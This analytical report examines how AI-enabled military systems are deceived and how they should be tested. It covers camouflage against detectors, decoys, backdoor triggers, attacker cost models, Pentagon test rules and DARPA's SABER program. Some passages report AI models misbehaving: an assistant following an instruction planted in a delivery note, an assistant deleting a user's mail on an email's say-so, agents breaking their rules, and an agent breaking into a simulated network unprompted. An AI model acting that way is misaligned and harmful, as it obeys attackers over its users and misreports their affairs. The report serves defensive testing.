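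The Russians apparently applied the same idea to ships. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported that parts of some Black Sea Fleet warships had a new coat of black, infrared-suppressing paint, which would break up the ships' outlines. At Engels-2, the Russians also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, probably to draw missiles to empty concrete.

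It is unknown whether any of this worked. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked several air bases in Operation Spider's Web. An Associated Press story carried by This Is Tucson describes video of drones flying over and under Russian aircraft, some covered with tires, and The Moscow Times (2025) also found tires on wings in the strike footage. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that, for at least some of the attack, Ukraine used algorithms trained on images of Russian aircraft in Ukrainian museums, though those aircraft presumably had no tires on their wings.

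So tires don't stop a drone from reaching an aircraft. That is little evidence of whether they confuse software, because a drone steered by a person doesn't need to recognize anything. Nobody has published hit rates for aircraft with and without tires. The purpose of the tires is also uncertain, since experts told the Associated Press that they might also offer some primitive protection from the blast.

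Moore's more useful point was that if it takes six months to retrain a model to recognize a plane with tires, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. If the defender needs d days to retrain and the enemy then needs r days to change the covering, the model fails for d out of every d + r days. On Moore's figures, d is about 180 and r is 1, so the model fails more than 99% of the time. With the same r, it would still fail 93% of the time if retraining took two weeks, and half the time if retraining took one day. This calculation assumes that every new covering works and that the enemy learns at once when an old one has stopped working. The second assumption is generous to the enemy, because a model's owner doesn't announce an update.

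### Striped trucks

The most recent case is the closest to the drone-video tool. In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks painted in bold black and white stripes. Ukraine had been hunting trucks far behind the front with drones, including the American-made Hornet. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which AI may have flagged, and then flies at it without further steering. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, adds that the Hornet's developers trained its software on thousands of hours of video of Russian vehicles. The public knows more about this system than about most targets of such tricks, but doesn't know the model's design or error rate.

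Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", the same problem as the cardboard box. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, said that a detector learns to associate colors, patterns and textures with its labels. Stripes don't change the truck's shape, so if they fool a detector, that detector depends heavily on surface appearance.

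Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist, compares the stripes with adversarial examples such as a plastic turtle that a computer classified as a rifle. Researchers computed the pattern on the turtle's shell, but nothing published suggests that anyone did the same for the stripes. The trucks carried at least two quite different designs, one of straight bands and one of leaf-like swirls, and someone could have painted either by hand, guided only by an idea of what might work.

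Nobody has published a measurement of the effect, and the experts disagree about it. Defence Express, a Ukrainian outlet that Vesti.bg quotes, expects little benefit because an operator won't care about the paint and may not notice it through a thermal camera. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* also says that infrared may be unaffected. It adds that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

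The objection about the operator applies only if the operator looks at the truck. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology body, says that a human always authorizes a strike. But if one person oversees several drones and relies on software to point out vehicles, a truck that the software never flags may pass without anyone deciding whether to strike it.

Retraining a detector on striped trucks can cause false alarms on civilian vehicles. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana, Branka Marijan warned that a system trained too hard on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. De Cubber similarly said that a detector trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military. Suppose 50 striped army trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles use a road, and retraining raises detection of the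 trucks from 20% to 90% and false alarms on the civilian vehicles from 0.1% to 2%. The software would find 35 more trucks but also flag 38 more civilian vehicles, and a test that counted only the trucks would record the first change and miss the second.

### Wooden tanks and inflatable launchers

Decoys supply the features that software uses to recognize a target, rather than removing them as stripes and tires do. Ukraine has used many decoys. In 2024 a Russian Lancet drone attacked a wooden copy of a Leopard 2A4 tank under a camouflage net, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Russia also released video of a drone destroying what looked like an American-made rocket launcher, which Forces News' *The art of deception* identified as an inflatable by the designer Victor Talanov. In January 2026, a drone from Russia's Rubicon unit hit a full-size model of an F-16 at an airfield about 125 miles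 from the front. SOFX (2026) reports that the unit itself confirmed the target was a decoy, so it isn't certain that anyone in the unit was fooled.

These strikes show that decoys attract weapons, but they aren't evidence about machine learning, because a video of a hit doesn't show whether a person or a program picked the target. The cheap unarmed drones that Russia mixes into its swarms aren't evidence about it either. They carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make them resemble armed drones, and this works on air defenses whether or not the defenses contain a trained model.

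*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a deception that Maurin saw work on people. In January 2025, at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench whose ownership was in doubt. Within two minutes, enemy soldiers came out of a bunker to check, and a drone filmed them. Maurin argues that armies should now also design deception for the enemy's automated chain of sensors and classifiers. He founded a company that develops decoys, so he had a commercial reason to claim more, but he describes the effect on classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result".

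Sources disagree on how good a decoy has to be. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately discount a plain inflatable F-35. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute defends "good enough" decoys of medium quality, partly because the enemy's processing power is limited. The number of decoys may matter more than their quality. Suppose ten real launchers stand among 30 decoys, and the software accepts 95% of the launchers and 40% of the decoys as real. Fewer than half of its 21 or 22 alerts would be real launchers, even though it rejected most of the decoys.

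To measure what the strike videos leave out, a tester can show analysts the same decoy with and without the software's box around it. If analysts accept the decoy as real more often with the box, the model has made the decoy more effective.

### An instruction in a delivery note

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, a kind of deception with no real counterpart in image models. An attacker places an instruction in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The attacker needs no account on the system, only a way to get a document to the model.

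Suppose a battalion's supply office uses an assistant built on a language model to read suppliers' delivery notes every morning and draft a summary for a clerk. The battalion ordered 1,000 cases of drinking water and received 400. The supplier's note ends with an instruction, in small type, for any software that processes the note to record the order as complete. A clerk reading the note would dismiss the instruction, but the assistant may follow it and report the water order as complete.

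*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2025, gives some idea of how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic ran 123 test cases, based on 29 attack scenarios, on an assistant that could read and act on web pages and email. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the unprotected assistant deleted the user's mail without asking.

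If an enemy sends ten different documents, each with an independent 11.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.888¹⁰, or about 70%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern from a public contest to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Contestants typed some attacks directly and hid others in material that the agents read. About 3% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

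Both tests used civilian tasks and models that are now more than a year old, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the success rates can't be applied to a military assistant in 2026. Red teams still need to test with many attempts, because a low success rate per document gives little protection against an attacker who can try many documents.

Prompt injection is both an adversarial machine learning problem and a cybersecurity problem. It exploits the model's failure to separate instructions from information, which no firewall will correct, but the damage depends on what the assistant's account allows it to do.

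| What the assistant may do | What happens if it obeys the note |
|---|---|
| Draft a summary | The clerk reads that the water has arrived |
| Edit the stock record | The record shows 600 cases that don't exist |
| Place and cancel orders | Nobody orders the missing water |
| Send messages outside the battalion | A differently worded note could have it send out the stock list |

An administrator can remove the last three rows in an afternoon without knowing anything about language models. The first row remains, because an assistant that isn't allowed to write a summary is useless. A clerk who compares the summary with the pallets would catch the error, but would have to do some of the work that the assistant was supposed to save. When Microsoft's testers used a planted instruction to extract users' data, they also needed both a model that followed it and a system that ran the model's script.

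Network testers would probably check the account's permissions and never write the sentence at the bottom of the note. A team that tested only the model would count how often the model obeyed that sentence, but wouldn't know whether obeying it only put a wrong line in a summary or left a battalion without water.

### Old deception under a new name

An experienced officer might object that none of this is new, that armies already have people who understand deception, and that calling a wooden tank an attack on AI only gives it a fashionable label. *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys*, an older US Army thesis, used examples from the Second World War and Operation Desert Storm, together with computer wargames, to argue that decoys help when commanders build them into a plan of maneuver.

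The objection is largely right about the wooden tank. The decoy has to look like a tank to both a person and a model, and someone who builds good decoys for one will probably build passable ones for the other. But the objection fails for the striped truck. An expert in hiding vehicles from people would never paint a truck in black and white, because that makes it easier for people to see. The cardboard box would also be a poor choice against a sentry. Experience in deceiving people therefore leads testers away from some of the tricks most worth trying against a model.

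The Marines succeeded without any training in machine learning, which is some evidence against the reply that testers need to understand how models fail. But they did know what the detector had been trained on. A red team can give its soldiers the same advantage by having a developer describe the training data in a few pages, then asking the soldiers what the data left out. The soldiers also need to know which sensors the system uses. Otherwise they may spend a day painting a truck to hide it when the system uses infrared.

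The cases call for different combinations of skill.

| Case | Who should look for it | What they should measure |
|---|---|---|
| People in disguise | Soldiers good at stalking, with someone who knows the training data | Detections of disguised people and of people walking normally |
| Covered aircraft, stored picture | An engineer who knows how the seeker compares images | Match score as the covering grows |
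| Painted vehicles, trained detector | A machine-learning tester and a camera specialist | Misses for each pattern and sensor, and false alarms on civilian vehicles |
| Decoys | Decoy builders and the analysts who use the tool | Decoys that the software accepts, and those that analysts then accept |
| Instructions in documents | Someone who writes prompts well and someone who knows account permissions | How often the model obeys, and what the account then lets it do |

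Only the trial with painted vehicles clearly needs a machine learning specialist to run it, and even that specialist should start with a tarpaulin and house paint. If those hide the truck as well as a computed pattern does, the detector is vulnerable to almost anyone, including an enemy with no laboratory.

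## Comparing what each route costs the attacker

A crew can throw a tarpaulin over a truck in ten minutes, whereas computing an adversarial pattern may take a laboratory weeks. The economic case for the practitioners' slogan depends on comparisons like this one. In a talk on their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said that a real attacker picks the strategy that reaches his objective with the fewest resources. No system is foolproof, so a defense works by making the attacker spend more time and money to succeed, or by making the consequences of failure worse, for instance because he gets caught.

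Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, used the same reasoning in a 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He wrote that building a tool that produces many different computed attacks with no obvious mark in common takes more resources than the optimization. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them at scale. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the attackers in research papers tend to be subtle and don't operate at scale. A state that paints four trucks for one operation is closer to that kind of attacker than to the large-scale attacker Berlin had in mind.

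Others argue that anyone able to compute a good attack could do something easier. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "far easier" to hack in and swap the labels for "gun" and "turtle" than to build a turtle that a model takes for a gun. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris advise most companies against paying for models that resist computed attacks. A 2023 version of the article argues that someone who can secretly alter a patient's scan to fool a diagnostic model could change the diagnosis in the patient's record with much less work.

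Both arguments assume that the attacker is already inside the system he wants to affect. An enemy who copies the drone tool's model from a contractor's computer still can't take the easier option of swapping labels on a closed military network, because he has no access to that network.

### A contest to fool seven models

A 2021 contest gives unusually detailed evidence of how much effort people need to fool a model. The organizers provided ten artificial phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants earned a point each time a detector gave an altered page a phishing probability below 0.1, for a maximum of 70, but the page had to look exactly the same in a browser. They couldn't see inside the detectors but could query them as often as they liked, and ties went to the team with fewer queries. According to *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) by CUJO AI, which supplied the detectors,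 nine participants entered and four earned full marks.

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First (two people) | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third (one person) | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

Ryan Reeves, who placed third, tried popular websites from a list until he found one, Adobe's home page, that all seven detectors accepted. He then hid the phishing page in its code. The winners, two data scientists from Kaspersky, encoded the phishing page as text and added passages from the Bible so that the mix of characters looked natural. They had considered training copies of the detectors and attacking those, but that would have taken too many queries. In their write-up, they say they relied on "domain expertise and chance" and used no adversarial machine learning techniques as such.

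However, the winners used the detectors' scores. They submitted clean pages, then an empty page containing only their decoding script, to see what raised the scores. An enemy on the road gets no score from the drone tool, so expertise might help him less.

The winners' attack used 47% fewer queries than Reeves's but took more time. Two people over 42 days makes 84 person-days, seven times Reeves's 12 (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight times). These figures count calendar days rather than hours worked, and the winners made their first submission only on day 31, so the real gap may be smaller.

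At those upper limits, the winners spent 72 extra person-days to save 288 queries, or a quarter of a person-day per query. A phisher who can query a detector easily would never make that trade. An enemy who has to drive a truck under a drone for each query, and then find out whether anyone noticed, might well make it. Query counts are therefore a poor measure of a phisher's effort but a better one for attacks on the drone tool.

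Making many queries also achieves little without insight. The contestant in last place made 110,222 queries and earned three points. CUJO AI's own testers knew something about the detectors' internals and still used about 5,000 queries to get full marks, though they had no reason to limit the number. The fourth-placed team made many queries, but these were automated and probably took little human effort.

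The detectors examined only a page's code, and the Kaspersky team notes that working products don't rely on that alone. But a malware contest the year before, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, had a similar result. The winning defense stopped 77% of the malware submitted, but the winning attackers got all their samples past every detector, including the winning one, by embedding the malware in another program.

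### The labor that papers leave out

Research papers rarely give the figures needed for a comparison like the one between Reeves and the winners. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% never mentioned cost. Only three gave an amount in dollars, and those covered only expenses. Attack papers usually counted queries, while defense papers measured how much the defense reduced performance. According to the talk, none of the papers measured human labor; according to the more cautious written version, they often overlooked it.

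Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating labor from the time needed to write an attack's code, which a code repository's history can help reveal. They call the method imperfect. It would miss most of the work behind an adversarial patch on a truck, because code repositories don't record outdoor trials.

### Staff-days per success

A planner can still compare routes with rough estimates. If an attempt costs C staff-days on average and succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, so

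cost per success = C/p

In this invented example, an enemy wants to keep the drone tool from alerting analysts to a column of trucks. Breaking in and suppressing the alerts takes 300 staff-days and works 50% of the time. Computing a patch without access to the model takes 200 staff-days and works 10% of the time. The enemy could also try to steal the model, which takes 300 staff-days and works 50% of the time. He spends another 100 staff-days on a patch only if the theft succeeds, and that patch works 30% of the time.

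| Route | Average cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in and suppress alerts | 300 | 50% | 600 |
| Compute a patch without the model | 200 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Steal the model, then compute a patch | 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 350 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% | 2,333 |

On these figures, the slogan is right by a factor of more than three. But if the enemy can't reach the fielded tool through any network, the first row no longer applies. The third row still does, because the developer and its contractors keep copies of the model elsewhere. The enemy would then compute a patch without stealing anything, which would take 2,000 staff-days.

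If breaking in took half the effort, theft followed by a patch would fall to (150 + 50)/0.15 = 1,333 staff-days and become the easiest route. A much smaller reduction would be enough, since the two routes take equal effort when a theft takes 250 staff-days instead of 300. Easier intrusion can therefore make computed attacks more attractive, whereas a planner relying on the slogan would expect the opposite.

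This result depends on the example's assumption that a stolen copy triples the attacker's success rate. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge, which would support a factor of three. RAND's experiment found a much smaller gain. If a stolen copy raised success only from 10% to 12%, theft plus a patch would take 5,833 staff-days, or 3,333 if breaking in took half the effort, and would not be worthwhile.

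The table's figures, however, include a new theft of the model after every failed patch. An attacker who can keep the copy and try new patches until one works would spend, on average, 300/0.5 = 600 on the theft and 100/0.3 = 333 on the patches, or 933 in total. That is less than half the cost of the patch without the model, even at the old price of entry. This estimate holds only if the program hasn't replaced the model in the meantime and a failed patch doesn't make the next one much less likely to work. If the patches fail because the camera can't resolve them, more attempts won't help.

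The enemy might get the model without a break-in. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers took apart a Cylance antivirus product, found material that its detector treated as a sign of a harmless file, and showed that adding this material to malware got the malware past the detector. They could do this because the company sold the product to home users. An army that captures a drone with the model on board is in much the same position. If extracting the model takes 50 staff-days and works 80% of the time, each success takes an average of (50 + 0.8 × 100)/(0.8 × 0.3) = 542 staff-days, slightly less than breaking into a tool with a network connection.

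### When there is only one chance

An attacker can hide a truck with less work than any of these routes requires. If a tarpaulin takes ten staff-days to organize and works as often as the patch computed without the model, each success takes 100 staff-days, compared with 2,000 for the patch. An attacker who only wanted to minimize work would therefore have no reason to compute a patch.

However, comparing cost per success makes sense only if the attacker can keep trying. An enemy moving a brigade on one particular night has only one attempt. If success is worth V staff-days to him, and an attempt takes C staff-days and succeeds with probability p, its average net value is pV − C. That is 0.1V − 10 for the tarpaulin and 0.15V − 350 for theft plus a patch. Theft plus a patch is worth more once V exceeds 6,800 staff-days, about 27 years of one person's work.

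Few phishing pages are important enough to justify a computed attack, but a surprise assault by a brigade may be. These higher stakes are a better reason to expect computed attacks from states than the common assumption that states have unlimited resources, which Apruzzese and colleagues reject. A state with a limited budget will still try the tarpaulin first when it can tolerate failure.

The attacker's gain from an attack can also differ greatly from the victim's loss. If the victim of a ransomware attack refuses to pay, the attacker gains nothing, but the victim still has to rebuild its computers.

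### When resisting computed attacks pays

Raff and colleagues carry the accounting over to the defender. Developers can train a model to resist computed attacks, but the training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, a the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the resistant model gives up. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that none fools the resistant one, which makes only its usual errors. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even at

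z = A × a

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a resistant model is worth having only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which would leave it at 94.05%. This is why Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build one.

They also say that an error caused by an attacker can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the break-even point becomes

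z = A·a·k/(1 − a + a·k)

For k = 100 and attacks still at 1% of inputs, z rises to about 48 points, so even a badly weakened model would be worth having. But if attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs, z falls back to 0.94 points. For the drone tool, the rarity of attacks lowers z and the severity of errors raises it, so a planner needs to know both to tell whether resistance is worthwhile.

### AI lowers the price of a break-in

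Much of an intruder's work is reading, writing and trying things on a computer, which AI can increasingly do. The clearest measurement is of phishing emails written for a single recipient. Criminals used to have to research each target by hand, but a language model can now collect public information about a person and write the email with no human involvement. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that such emails raised the click rate on links by a factor of 2.4 in a large field study.

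If 5% of a contractor's staff click on a generic email, an intruder has to email 59 people for a 95% chance of at least one click. If 12% click, he has to email only 24, so fewer people might report him. He still has to turn a click into a break-in, so his chance of breaking in won't rise by the same factor as the click rate.

Cheaper labor also changes which targets are worth attacking. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarizes a model by Carlini and colleagues in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. Attackers used to concentrate on software with millions of users because only that many users could repay the cost. If the cost collapses, thousands of niche programs become worthwhile targets. Military applications are often niche programs, with a few hundred users and one buyer. As attacks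 get cheaper, obscurity gives these programs less protection from ordinary criminals.

If AI agents carry out a whole break-in without a human team, each attempt costs almost nothing in labor. The attacker still has to pay for computing, which staff-days don't measure.

A planner who estimates the chance of success, p, from a test of such agents has to check what the test measured. Suppose an agent breaks into a simulated network in 30 of 100 runs without being told to attack. If it tried in only 40 runs, it succeeded in 75% of its attempts, so using 30% as p would understate the threat from an agent that an enemy orders to attack. But a defended military network might stop the agent more often than the simulated one did.

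### AI and the price of a computed attack

Computation was never the attacker's main burden in a computed attack, and there are signs that adding more brings diminishing returns. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests an attack called GCG, which uses gradients to choose promising changes to a file, tries many of them and keeps the best. Trying more candidates at each step raised the success rate only to a limited extent, because the gradient had already identified the changes that mattered. The paper also considers an attacker who picks changes at random and keeps the best, which requires no gradients but loses their guidance.

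AI could save more by doing the programmer's work, such as building the substitute model and fixing the attack when it fails. But somebody still has to print the patch, mount it on a truck and fly a drone over it in different weather. Suppose a quarter of the labor on a patch and all of the labor on an intrusion is done at a computer, and AI does 90% of that computer work without changing the chances of success.

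| Route | Staff-days per success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Break in and suppress alerts | 600 | 60 |
| Compute a patch without the model | 2,000 | 1,550 |
| Steal the model, then compute a patch | 2,333 | 458 |

The cost of the break-in falls to a tenth, while the cost of the patch made without the model falls by only about a fifth. If the enemy can reach the tool, AI strengthens the case for testing the network. If he can't, stealing the model and then making a patch becomes by far the cheaper of the two remaining routes, and almost all of the saving comes from the theft. These figures are invented too, but the pattern will hold as long as outdoor work is harder to automate than computer work.

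Attacks on language models require no outdoor work. An attacker targeting the supply assistant that reads delivery notes can use software to write a planted instruction, test it on a similar model, and revise it thousands of times with almost no human labor. The cost of computed attacks is therefore likely to fall much faster for systems that read documents than for systems that watch roads.

### Exposure, deniability and reuse

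The staff-days an attack takes don't include what the attacker loses if he is detected. An intruder who has been secretly reading the tool's alerts for a year may value that access at 1,000 staff-days. If tampering has a 40% chance of exposing him, each attempt adds an expected loss of 400 staff-days, and the total per success in the first row of the original table rises from 600 to (300 + 400)/0.5 = 1,400 staff-days.

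A patch can also expose the attacker. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed pattern, worn on a hat, that is meant to defeat face recognition. They point out that anyone who sees such an obvious sticker can tell that the wearer is hiding his identity. A strange pattern on a truck's roof could likewise make an analyst look more closely, whereas a tarpaulin would look ordinary.

Deniability matters most before a war starts. A state that breaks into a foreign contractor's network commits a hostile act and may face sanctions or retaliation if investigators trace the intrusion back to it. It can legally paint its own trucks on its own territory, so it has nothing to deny. A cautious state therefore has some reason to prefer a patch even if it takes more staff-days than an intrusion, at least if it can build one without stealing the model first.

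Reusing a patch design can considerably reduce the work needed per patch. If an attacker spends 200 staff-days on a design and one more on each of 50 trucks, the total is 250. With a 10% chance that the design works, this hides five trucks on average, at 50 staff-days each. But all the trucks carry the same design, so there is a 90% chance that none are hidden, and the attacker may not find out until the trucks are shelled.

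A working design also expires. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model every quarter to limit how long an attack stays useful. On that schedule, one person who needs 100 days to build a patch from a stolen copy of the model will finish after the program has replaced it. A team of four can finish in 25 days and use the patch for the remaining 65. Both spend 100 staff-days, so the comparison has to include elapsed time as well as labor. The attacker can also lose the design early, since a single captured truck gives the defender the whole pattern to train on.

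## What defense test rules and programs ask for

Pentagon rules require testers to cover both break-ins and attacks on the model, even though an enemy may find a break-in far easier than computing a patch that fools the model. A planner has to meet those requirements before she assigns any hours according to her own view of the threat. The department's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how, according to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity.

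Rules on testing against intruders are older than rules on testing against attacks on models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity tests during operational testing to include representative users and a realistic environment. These can include network defenders, the help desk and any other system that exchanges data with the one under test. Since late 2024, a newer instruction has overridden these provisions wherever the two conflict, according to the *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024) from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university.

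### One line in a manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, requires testers to attack the model. It covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems. Live fire testing examines whether a system survives attack. Testers must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". They must also consider the extra openings that the data, the model and the sensors give an attacker.

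The same line also requires intrusion testing, because it obliges testers to follow a companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which replaced older memos on cyber vulnerability, electromagnetic effects and cloud services. A program must therefore do both kinds of test, but the AI manual doesn't specify how much of each. Testers set the scope from a risk assessment based on the mission. A planner who spent 95% of testing hours on the network would probably meet the written requirements, as long as the other 5% addressed everything in the list at least briefly.

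The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. The definition doesn't mention computation, so covering a truck with a tarpaulin qualifies. That is useful for anyone who wants to test simple deception, but it also means a team could record evasion as tested without computing an adversarial patch. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data using AI techniques, which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than the theft of a model. A planner who wants someone to try stealing the drone tool's model should therefore write that explicitly into the test plan.

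The manual requires testers to evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its interaction with the people who use it, but makes adversarial testing of the model alone optional. This priority makes sense because a test of the detector alone would have missed the sign memory in some of the commercial cars described earlier. But a whole-system test can miss a weak model if a second sensor compensates for it, and the weakness may then go unnoticed until that sensor fails.

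The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The supply assistant that reads delivery notes therefore need not be tested for evasion or poisoning, although Anthropic's figures suggest that planted instructions often work. Test plans must still account for hallucinations, even though these are mainly a fault of generative models.

### Test pictures and access for testers

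The Department of Defense's manual partly guards against false labels like those that hid the backdoor in the relabeled-truck example. It requires testers to keep an independent set of data that shares no item with the training data and that the developers never receive. The set should include kinds of examples outside the range of the training data, to show how the model performs under changed conditions.

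However, the contractor that supplied the training data could also supply a test set made up of different images, so the safeguard works only if someone else labels the test set.

The program manager must also give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers are supposed to help shape the contract so that it covers the developer's computing environment and the model's trained weights. This amounts to granted access, in which a red team is given a foothold or model information instead of having to obtain it through an attack. Testers need to arrange this access before the contract is signed, because a planner who joins the program two years later may find that the company never agreed to hand over the weights.

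These requirements apply to AI-enabled systems on every Pentagon acquisition path, but DOT&E reviews exceptions and deviations only for systems on its oversight list. Programs that DOT&E has removed from the list since May 2025 must still run the same tests if they remain separate programs, but DOT&E no longer reviews their reasons for departing from the manual.

### Permission to operate

An authorizing official has to accept a military system's cyber risks in writing before the system can run on a network. Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote the memo described earlier, was the authorizing official for the Army's prototype command network. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how the process applies to AI. Most of the guide is advice, though it cites binding policy throughout.

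The computers and software that host a model need an authorization to operate. The model itself goes through a lighter cybersecurity assessment instead, and staff add the evidence to the host system's file. The evidence includes integrity checks, code review, a list of software components and performance test results. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization unless the risk changes.

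For a program that retrains the drone tool every three months, this means four new models a year under one authorization. That is reasonable, because a full authorization each quarter would leave analysts with old models much of the time. But the program then relies on the lighter assessment to catch a bad model, and much of that assessment consists of scans for known software flaws, all of which a model trained on false labels can pass.

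The guide does include a useful step that neither network testers nor model testers would be likely to take alone. When a scan finds a serious flaw in the hosting system, administrators fix it, and then data scientists retest the model to check that the fix hasn't harmed it. If administrators replace the drone tool's outdated video decoder, for example, the new version closes a hole an intruder could have used. But it may also render colors slightly differently, and a model trained on the old colors may find fewer trucks.

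Cyber staff also receive a list of possible attacks on models in operation, including data poisoning, reverse engineering and adversarial manipulation of data. The Department of Defense advises that trustworthy suppliers can prevent most threats that arise when a program acquires AI, but that programs still need to test in a realistic, contested environment. The advice includes no standard for how much evidence is enough.

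Authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. If subtle tampering causes a model to miss trucks, both the official and the tester could overlook it, because the misses aren't the official's responsibility and the tester may attribute them to bad weather or thin training data.

Network testing has gained a stronger rule. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), took effect on February 25, 2026. It covers tests done while engineers are still building or updating a system. According to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026), military organizations must plan, pay for, carry out and report cyber tests throughout a system's life, with adversarial testing and more attention to supply chains.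 A supply-chain test could cover the labeling contractor, where the hypothetical intrusion began.

### The National Academies put cyber defense first

In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies committee advising the Department of the Air Force concluded that the most likely risks to AI-enabled systems come from cyber access to the data, the model, the software or the output. The committee called strong cyber defense the first line of defense against "many (probably most)" adversarial attacks and wrote that traditional threats, such as insiders and software flaws, frequently dominate the new ones.

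This is a group of experts' judgment rather than a count of attacks, so it adds little to the thin record examined earlier. Its practical advice is more valuable. The committee wanted testers to extend ordinary cyber tests by attacking the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality. For the drone tool, an attack on availability would delay the alerts, one on integrity would change the weights or the labels, and one on confidentiality would copy the model. A network team that gets in should therefore carry on until it reaches the model. Judging by DOT&E's summary of its cyber assessments for fiscal year 2025, few teams seem to do so.

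The committee did not think cyber defense would be enough. An enemy can still use camouflage, concealment and deception, which can mislead the model in operation and spoil the data that programs later collect for training. The committee singled out backdoors as particularly insidious because nobody can test for every trigger.

A tester might consider triggers in 20 colors, ten shapes, ten positions on the truck and five sizes. That makes 10,000 possible triggers, and testing each on 50 pictures would take half a million pictures. If she has time to test only 200 triggers, chosen at random, she has a 2% chance of including the right one. Her real chances are somewhat better, because a model trained to ignore trucks with an orange panel may also ignore trucks with a red one. But triggers can also be patterns that nobody would think to list.

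The committee therefore proposed a different test, in which testers make the model fail on purpose, as a backdoor would, and check whether the software monitoring the model detects the failure. This takes hours instead of months, and it tests a defense that would work against triggers nobody has imagined. The National Academies recommend such monitors for attacks that lower a model's overall performance. A backdoor that hides four trucks out of 200 would barely change the daily total, so testers should simulate small failures as well as large ones. Otherwise they may approve a monitor that detects only large failures.

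The committee also expected attacks on AI to evolve as quickly as network attacks did in the early 2000s, so its ranking of 2023 threats may become outdated.

### SABER's premise and its hypothesis

The Pentagon's main attempt to find out how such attacks work in the field is SABER, a DARPA research program managed by Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian. DARPA invited proposals in March 2025 with *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

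DARPA's SABER program is based on the premise that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown (DARPA, *SABER*). Researchers have usually had complete control over the data and full access to the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Their success rates are therefore an upper limit on what an enemy could achieve, and how close a real attack would come is unknown.

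The field trials described earlier broadly support this premise. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the umbrella that lured commercial drones, but researchers, not an enemy, used it. The premise doesn't justify ignoring computed attacks, since it means only that nobody knows how well they work on military systems.

Three months after the testing manual began requiring programs to test for poisoning and evasion, Bastian (2025) told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. Cyber testers had a six-phase process that ended with a full adversarial assessment. For AI, he listed only conceptual work and isolated searches for weaknesses, so the requirement came before there was a method for meeting it.

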